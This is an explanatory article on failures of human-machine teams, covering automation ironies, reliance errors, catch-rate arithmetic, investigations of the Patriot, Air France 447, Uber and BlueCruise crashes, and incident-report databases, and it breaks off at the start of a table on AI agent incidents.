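# Learning from past failures of human-machine teams

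## Joint tasks, failures and the quantities that describe them

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other's work in a shared task. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out some steps of a task without a person directing each one. Examples of such teams are a driver and a lane-keeping car, or a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have examined these teams for decades, mostly under the name "automation".

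Many related terms have since come into use. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list ten, several of which differ mainly in how much independence the machine has. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reserve "automation" for machines that do a narrow, preprogrammed job, such as an autopilot, and "autonomy" for machines that make decisions independently and adapt to situations they were not designed for. They concede that the distinction is partly subjective. The definition used here covers both automation and autonomy, because the same failures occur with both.

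### Four ways of sharing a task

In supervision, the machine does the work while a person watches and steps in when necessary. A familiar example is a car that holds its lane and speed on the motorway while the driver stays ready to steer. The takeover is the moment the person resumes control, whether or not the machine prompts them.

In an advisory arrangement, the machine advises and the person decides. A spell-checker underlines a word, and the writer, who can also read the sentence, changes the word or leaves it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) groups spell-checkers with collision warnings and patient monitors, all of which flag something and leave the judgement to the user.

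A person and a machine can also divide the cases between them. For example, a postal sorting machine reads most envelopes itself and sends the ones it can't read to a clerk. Deferral is the rule by which the machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The clerk never sees the envelopes the machine kept, including any it misread.

Finally, a person can delegate a whole task to an agent, such as booking a trip or repairing a bug, and then look at the result. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes between giving the machine only a high-level goal and choosing from a "playbook" of preset behaviours. Both promise to save effort, but the committee worries that a person who hands over work in such large pieces may be slower to notice that something needs attention.

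Real systems mix these arrangements and switch between them. US Air Force fighters carry a system that takes over the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee notes that the system has a reputation for saving several lives but may also make pilots complacent.

### What counts as a failure

An accident ends in injury, damage or loss, and somebody usually looks into it. Underperformance is quieter: the team's result is worse than its better member would have achieved alone. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an early experiment in which computer help made results worse, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and now had the computer to check as well. Nobody would file a report about that. To see it at all, one has to know how the person and the machine would each have done separately. (The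 happier outcomes also have names: synergy, when the team beats both of its members, and augmentation, when it merely beats the person.)

Accidents and underperformance can begin with a machine error, such as a misread image, with a human error, such as a driver steering the wrong way despite having everything needed to steer correctly, or in the exchange between the two. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through a hypothetical system that advises air traffic controllers on a new landing order when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. Even a sound proposal is useless if it takes too long to understand or keeps changing while the controller reads it, and the fault need not lie in the scheduling or the controller's judgement.

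Mode confusion, in which a person misreads what the machine is currently set to do, is the best-studied failure of this sort. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) illustrates it with a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but switches off the television because the remote is in TV mode. In a cockpit, the same mistake can send the aircraft somewhere the pilot did not intend. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that each added mode demands more of the supervisor, who must know more about the system and also keep track of which mode is active and what the machine is doing in it. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, explains that the error requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a device that interprets the same input differently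 from one setting to the next.

*Perspectives on Human Error* describes a pattern common to aviation, industry and medicine, in which the people involved blame the person at the controls (the "sharp end") for undermining a system that otherwise worked as designed. The search for causes then tends to stop, so a count of "human errors" may include many failures of the exchange between person and machine.

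### Late takeover and the ironies of automation

A takeover is late when it can no longer prevent the harm. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, argued that the job itself causes late takeovers, which are easy to blame on inattention.

She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The main ones are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

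Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while an unpractised one overshoots and swings around the target. Automation removes the routine work that keeps operators in practice, so after a long spell of monitoring, even a skilled operator may start to overshoot. The operator then also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Takeovers happen when something is wrong, so they require more skill than routine operation.

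The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this and has to decide on very little information.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The machine may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic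 systems to "fail obviously".

Bainbridge's last difficulty is checking the computer's decisions, a problem that extends well beyond chemical plants. If an organisation installs a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The person can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

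Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on a few scattered studies and contains no failure rates. She did not argue against automation. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she proposed a period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the largest investment in training.

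Later research further supports parts of the argument. The National Academies committee reports a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while the machine works properly but can make them worse when it fails. It also cites experiments in which periods of manual work helped people keep their skills.

### Relying too much and too little

A person with well-practised skills can still misjudge when to rely on the machine. Over-reliance is following a machine that is wrong, or leaving it unchecked. Under-reliance is rejecting or not using a machine that is right. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the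 benefit of automation.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms that much of the field still uses. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation, and corresponds to under-reliance. *Abuse* is when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge had described, and misuse and disuse can follow.

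Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse and attributed many of them to designers ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 hour out of 1,000. Even an alarm that detects every fault and sounds in only 1% of normal hours will give about ten false alarms for every real fault, so an operator who has learned to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven.

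The same defect can lead to either disuse or misuse. Larwood and colleagues point out that controllers who repeatedly receive recommendations they cannot follow may stop looking at them (disuse) or accept them without understanding (misuse). According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, undue reliance on automated systems has led to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

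"Over-reliance" suggests laziness, and Alberdi and colleagues think it often misdescribes what happened. They studied software that marks possible cancers on breast X-rays. Tuning such a tool to miss fewer cancers usually makes it mark more harmless spots too, and readers spend time ruling each of those out. Under pressure, a reader may then leave part of the film unsearched and miss a cancer. That reader may have distrusted the tool, even though the error looks like the result of too much trust. In their study, extra errors with the tool could coexist with reported mistrust of it. Warning such a reader about complacency would not help, but reducing the number of false marks might. It is therefore safer to use "over-reliance" only for what the person did, and to leave the motive open until there is evidence about it.

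### A thousand cases

The harm done by a machine's errors depends on the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that the person notices and corrects in time. If a machine reads 1,000 images and gets 40 of them wrong, a person with a catch rate of 75% corrects 30 and leaves 10 uncorrected. If the catch rate falls to 40% because many of the 40 images are blurred and blur misleads people as well, the person corrects only 16 and leaves 24 uncorrected.

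In both situations below, the person working alone would get 250 of the 1,000 images wrong. The situations differ only in which images those are, so the second person need not be worse at the job.

| | Unrelated errors | Blur misleads both |
|---|---|---|
| Person's errors among the 40 images the machine gets wrong | 10 | 24 |
| Person's errors among the other 960 images | 240 | 226 |
| Person's errors in total | 250 | 250 |
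| Errors that get past both | 10 | 24 |

The machine is 96% accurate and the person 75% accurate in both columns, yet the second team lets through more than twice as many errors. A team's error rate therefore cannot be calculated from the separate accuracies of the person and the machine alone.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula, again for breast X-rays. The probability that both reader and tool miss a cancer is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. With the figures above, the product is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.010, which would be the joint miss rate if the errors were unrelated. The shared blur adds a covariance of 0.014, raising the rate to 0.024, or 24 cases in 1,000.

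The covariance can also be negative, when the reader and the tool are each good at cases the other finds difficult. A tool that excels at the cancers readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others, but a buyer who compared tools on accuracy alone would pass it over. Strigini and colleagues did not expect reader and tool to fail independently, and were unsure how feasible it would be to estimate the covariance. They also doubted that readers behave the same way with the tool as without it. If they don't, a catch rate calculated from how readers perform alone would be wrong.

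So far the calculation has assumed that the person never changes a correct result to a wrong one, but people do. If the person in the blurred case also overturns 2% of the machine's 960 correct readings, that adds about 19 errors to the 24, for a total of 43. The machine alone would have made 40. This team is far better than the person alone and slightly worse than the machine alone, so it shows both augmentation and underperformance.

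These counts mean little without the total of 1,000 images. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles, flights or cases, and it is the denominator of a failure rate. Twenty-four errors in 1,000 images is a rate 100 times higher than 24 in 100,000. The denominator of the catch rate is the number of errors the machine made, which is harder to determine because the log looks the same when the human and machine both miss something as when both are right. Telling these cases apart requires a verified outcome, which is the correct answer established independently of the team's decision. For a breast X-ray, it may arrive months later, if at all.

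Accident investigations are suited to explaining how a particular failure unfolded, and collections of incident reports to identifying what kinds of failure occur. Estimating how often failures occur requires operating records that include exposure. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given arrangement causes errors and whether another would prevent them.

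## What accident investigations show

An accident investigation starts from a known outcome and works backwards. For a human-machine team, investigators need to establish what the machine did, what the people could see and hear, and what they did in response. These are hard to separate because a recorder stores what the machine measured, which may differ from what the screen displayed.

### From the wreckage to a cause

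Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A search team recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. The recorders held about 1,300 kinds of flight data and two hours of cockpit sound, which were the main evidence for the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French agency that investigates civil aviation accidents.

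The recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand pilot's display, but the pilot flying sat on the right. BEA worked out part of what he saw from the memory of other onboard computers and from messages the aircraft sent to the ground. For about 40 seconds of the flight, it could only partly reconstruct his speed display. BEA has since asked for cameras that film the instrument panel.

The investigators fed the pilot's control movements into a simulation of the aircraft to separate their effects from those of the weather. The simulation covered less than a minute, because nobody had test data for an A330 flying so far outside its normal limits. It indicated that if he had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in height.

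BEA learned from training records what the pilots had practised, and crews who had met the same fault on other flights described how confusing it was. After establishing from the recordings what the pilots did, BEA brought in a group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to study why. This part of the work is inference. BEA gives six possible reasons why the crew did not act on the stall warning, and does not choose between them.

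To decide whether something caused an accident, investigators usually ask whether the accident would have happened without it. After a US missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado in 2003, the RAF's board of inquiry reasoned that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, so the broken one was a contributory factor. Many conditions pass this test, so investigators have to choose which ones to list and how far back to go. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the immediate cause as the missile destroying the aircraft and lists eight contributory factors. BEA instead set out a chain of events and an unranked list of factors that could explain it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, issues a "probable cause", often followed by contributing factors.

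### The Patriot shootings, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators do not see the aircraft or missile itself. As MIT Technology Review explains, the computer shows its conclusions as icons on a screen, and the system exchanges coded "friend or foe" signals with friendly aircraft.

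In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

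The RAF board found faults with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, with no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, intended to cover types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The battery could also have queried the aircraft with a second, unencrypted set of codes, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area.

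The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened next. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and helped examine the shootings.

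In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which has its own radar, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. This mode confusion arose from a precaution that commanders had added after the first accident.

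US Central Command's investigators emphasised something different, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post story held by the AI Incident Database. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. The distinction matters because better aircraft identification would do little about false tracks, which have no aircraft behind them.

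The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, examined both shootings in *Patriot System Performance* and cautioned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. It identified three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units shared far less information than people assumed. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. The panel recommended fixing the identification system, giving crews a better picture of the airspace and allowing operators more control over the system's major actions. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriots had engaged all nine missiles and none had done any damage.

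The Army had received warnings about automatic mode. Anecdotal reports described close calls in that mode during the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1992 Hawley wrote a paper urging caution about it. He says his conversations with the people who developed the system and its training "got nowhere". He has an obvious interest in this account, and the paper was not published until 2005, after the shootings. The Defense Science Board nevertheless agreed with him that operators had learned to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers a briefing that year in which the Army also acknowledged that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

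Hawley is less confident than the panel that more human control would solve the problem. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and argues that a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice. He wanted longer training built around difficult cases. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

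### Air France 447, 2009

The pilots of flight 447 had more than four minutes to respond, compared with one minute for the Patriot crew, and the aircraft was stalled for most of that time. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The emergency began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit while the autopilot flew.

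| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What the machine did | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switched off the autopilot, then the automatic thrust; displayed a false drop in speed | The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 5–8 | Sounded the stall warning twice, very briefly | Neither pilot mentioned it |
| 11 | Continued to show unreliable speeds | The other copilot announced that they had lost the speeds |
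| 13–20 | Listed failures, none of which clearly identified the speed problem | The other copilot read the messages out in no clear order, and then told his colleague several times to descend |
| 31 | Showed a correct speed again on the left | The pilot flying had begun to lower the nose, but the aircraft was still climbing |
| 46 | Began a continuous stall warning | The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again |
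| About 100 | Stopped the warning after 54 seconds, with the aircraft still stalled | The captain had just returned |
| About 130 | Restarted the warning as the nose came down | The pilot flying had at last pushed the nose down |
| 263 | Hit the sea | |

The pilots never identified the stall, though they had some reason to be confused. The aircraft's computers ignored the angle of the wings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped when the stall was deepest. It came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

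The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. For most of the time that the stall warning sounded continuously, the bars indicated a climb at 1,400 feet per minute. BEA could not tell whether the pilot followed them.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this autopilot did switch itself off with a clear warning, but the pilots were not told why. Several computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, yet each reported only how its own functions were affected. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was available, and both copilots had practised it in a simulator the previous winter, but neither had practised it, or flown by hand, at high altitude.

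The aviation industry already knew that ice could block pitot probes. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the model fitted to the flight 447 aircraft, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator had reviewed the icing events and decided not to make the replacement compulsory. BEA also faulted the system for learning from incidents because it had not revealed that crews repeatedly did not use the airspeed procedure.

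BEA issued 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue or flight recorders. Those that concern the human-machine team include:

- regular practice in hand flying, and in recovering from stalls at high altitude
- simulator sessions that take pilots by surprise
- a dedicated warning when the computers detect a problem such as disagreeing speeds
- a review of how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds
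- a review of the flight director, so that it disappears or gives suitable guidance in a stall
- compulsory analysis of the human factors in incidents that do not end in an accident.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB (2019) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

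The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's developers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

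The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The operator therefore heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman, when it was less than four metres away from her. The operator took hold of the wheel just before the impact and braked afterwards.

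The operator could have seen the road without an alert, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It identified the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight.

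Uber had come to rely more on the operator while doing less to support her. It disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In late 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one. Supervisors could review videos of operators at work but rarely did. A few days before the crash, a manager in the company's self-driving truck programme emailed executives to warn them about frequent accidents and poor operator behaviour, as The Information (2018) revealed in *The Uber Whistleblower's Email*.

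The NTSB recommended that companies be required to submit a safety assessment to the federal road safety regulator before testing on public roads, and that the regulator evaluate it. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing the risks of each test programme, including operator inattention, and told Uber to complete its safety management system. By then Uber had gone back to using two operators in each vehicle.

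### Two Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024

Unlike the Uber prototype, which had a paid operator, Ford's BlueCruise is a product for ordinary drivers. They may take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed that car's driver. The following week, another Ford using the system hit a stationary car at night in Philadelphia, and two people died.

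The NTSB's 2024 preliminary reports on both crashes give early facts but do not determine a probable cause, so they can't establish whether the drivers were inattentive or how much they relied on the system. Alcohol may also have played a part in Philadelphia, where prosecutors charged the Ford's driver with homicide while driving under the influence.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, reported in January 2025 after a separate inquiry that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected at 62 mph or more, to limit false detections. This helps explain what the car did. Uber had made a similar choice with its one-second delay. Both designs reduced false alarms but relied more on the person at the wheel.

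### What the cases have in common

| Case | Person's task before the failure | Cue missed or misread | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Watching a screen for ballistic missiles | An icon or track that wrongly indicated a missile | Close calls in 1991; Hawley's paper; poor identification in exercises |
| Air France 447 | Watching the autopilot in cruise | A stall warning that stopped and restarted | Icing on other flights |
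| Uber | Watching the road and the driving system | A pedestrian ahead, with an alert only at the last moment | A manager's email; unreviewed videos |
| BlueCruise | Watching the road | A stationary car ahead at night | NTSB reports on Tesla crashes, including one into a parked fire engine |

In every case the person was supervising, and the machine gave little or no useful warning that it was failing. The Patriot crews, unlike the others, were paying attention, but they had a wrong answer on the screen and little independent information to check it against, so telling them to concentrate harder would not have helped. The pilots of flight 447 had many warnings but could not tell which to believe. Tempe is the only case with clear evidence that the person was looking elsewhere, a problem that experimenters have studied directly.

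The time operators have to respond only partly explains whether they prevent an accident. An attentive operator might have prevented the Uber crash in 5.6 seconds, while the pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes and still did not understand their situation.

### Missing comparisons and hindsight

Four accidents cannot establish how often such failures happen. Even for the Patriot alone, the rate depends on what the two shootings of friendly aircraft are compared with. Two shootings in 41,000 friendly flights is about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, which is 18%. The Defense Science Board preferred to consider the millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate far lower.

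An accident also doesn't show how often the same conditions ended safely. To help answer that, the BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and the stall warning sounded on nine. None of the crews appears to have followed the airspeed procedure, yet every aircraft stayed within its normal limits. Failing to follow the procedure therefore can't by itself explain the loss of flight 447.

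On a fourteenth flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose firmly down, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. BEA chose its cases according to the data available, so they do not provide a success rate. However, the cases suggest that the response to the stall warning mattered more than the first mistaken pull on the controls.

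The "earlier warnings" in the table need the same sort of comparison. Large organisations receive many worrying memos and incident reports, and most are not followed by a disaster. An investigator who already knows what happened will search for the relevant ones and usually find some. Judging whether the Army or Uber should have acted also requires knowing how many equally serious warnings were not followed by an accident.

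Knowing the outcome affects judgement even when people try to set it aside. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average and a Gurkha victory at 21%. Students told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

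Professional investigators have months of evidence, unlike students reading a paragraph, but they can easily make the same mistake. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias. Reconstructing the displays second by second, as BEA did, offers some protection against this bias because it limits the question to what people could have known at the time.

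Investigators also bring assumptions about how accidents happen. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight Swedish investigation manuals. They found that each manual's underlying model of accidents directs investigators towards some causes and away from others. If a manual omits pressure from regulators or budgets, for example, its users are unlikely to report any. The evidence comes from the manuals, so it doesn't show how closely investigators follow them.

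The two inquiries into the Tornado shooting fit this argument. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a news item from the US military's media service, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed procedures. The RAF board accepted both points but counted the transponder as one of eight factors, which also included the American procedures and rules of engagement. The two sides had shared their evidence, so they differed largely in what they treated as a cause. National interest may also have played a part, and a press release naturally includes less than a board's summary.

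### The dispute over "human error"

Investigators disagree most about what it means to name a person's action as the cause. Many human factors researchers think an explanation should begin with "human error", since a competent person's mistake usually made sense to them at the time. These researchers worry that stopping at the error leaves the next person in the same position.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, even when that person had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Flight 447 is one of her main examples.

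What happened after the Tempe crash fits her description well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a military example, the 2017 collision between the USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The article traces such accidents, and the Patriot shootings, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. On that view, the causes begin even earlier than the design of the control room.

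Others reply that the search for distant causes can go too far. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who Moved My (Swiss) Cheese?*, argued that investigators had become so interested in organisational failings that they risked neglecting errors at the controls, which are sometimes the main cause. The Uber crash is hard to explain without the operator's conduct. She was watching television when her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought that paying attention might have been enough to prevent the crash. The simulation of flight 447 indicates that the pilot's inputs put a nearly stable aircraft into a climb.

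Separating cause from blame resolves much of the disagreement. A person's action can help cause an accident even if most people would have done the same, but blaming that person then does very little to prevent another. A practical test is to ask what similar people did in similar conditions. On the flights BEA studied, other crews also failed to use the airspeed procedure, and many of those it heard from found the stall warning hard to believe, which points to training and cockpit design. Unlike this crew, none of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. BEA could explain that part of the accident only by a combination of surprise, poor coordination and misleading displays.

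## What collections of incident reports show

Accident investigators may spend months on a single event. A collection of incident reports can cover thousands of events, but in far less detail. Many of these events ended with little or no harm, so the collection can reveal kinds of failure that have not yet caused a disaster. Its contents depend on who files the reports and what they gain or risk by doing so.

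### Who reports, and why

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report anything that went wrong or nearly did. NASA removes their names before adding a report to its public database. The FAA usually does not penalize someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

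A pilot who misread the autopilot's mode therefore has a good reason to report it. The pilot can also explain what they thought the aircraft was doing, which a flight recorder does not store. But people can only report what they noticed. This may be why incident reports before the loss of Air France 447 did not show how often crews skipped the airspeed procedure. A crew that never thought of the procedure would have had little reason to mention it.

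Carmakers have less to gain from reporting crashes voluntarily, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires them to. It issued the original order in 2021, and the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. The order covers both driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions. A prototype with an operator behind the wheel, like Uber's in Tempe, counts as an automated driving system.

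A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, even if the driver had since taken over. NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) explains that the 30 seconds allow for the time a handover takes and for possible mode confusion.

The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Makers and operators of these systems must also file monthly reports of many lesser collisions, including any with more than $1,000 of damage. A company that does not comply risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

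The threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to report every qualifying crash they hear about, but some hear about far more than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Another manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

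In the 2026 notice, NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for driver assistance. Makers of automated driving systems must report minor damage and usually have better data, so the higher count does not mean that automated driving is more dangerous. The 106 companies named in the order do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. In response to public comments, NHTSA declined to add mileage or near misses to the reporting requirements. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

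For chatbots, coding assistants and many other AI systems, the main public record of failures comes from the press. The AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) compile publicly reported cases of harm or controversy, with a summary and links to the coverage. They can include a case only if somebody made it public, often the person harmed or a journalist who thought it newsworthy. The company responsible usually has little reason to disclose it.

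### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University used both press-based databases to study failures between people and AI agents. They defined an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals. They counted chatbots and voice assistants as agents, as well as programs that edit files or buy things.

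On 17 June 2026, the two databases held 3,754 records between them. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed 29 duplicates. They then read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255:

- 135 did not involve a deployed agent
- 52 involved no actual failure or harm
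- 68 involved harm that arose somewhere other than between the agent and the people using or encountering it, such as in a dispute over training data.

That left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers had first screened 50 candidates separately to check that they agreed. They scored 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

The same two people drafted categories from a random 200 incidents and revised them with the rest of the team over more than 16 rounds. The two then separately coded the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the 12 failure modes and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. They divided the other 556 incidents between them. The scores suggest careful coding, but the two coders had written the categories together, and an outsider might apply them differently.

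Autonomy was "low" if the user took part in each step (453 incidents) and "high" if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed (242 incidents). For each autonomy level, the table gives the number of incidents with each failure mode and the percentage of all incidents at that level.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
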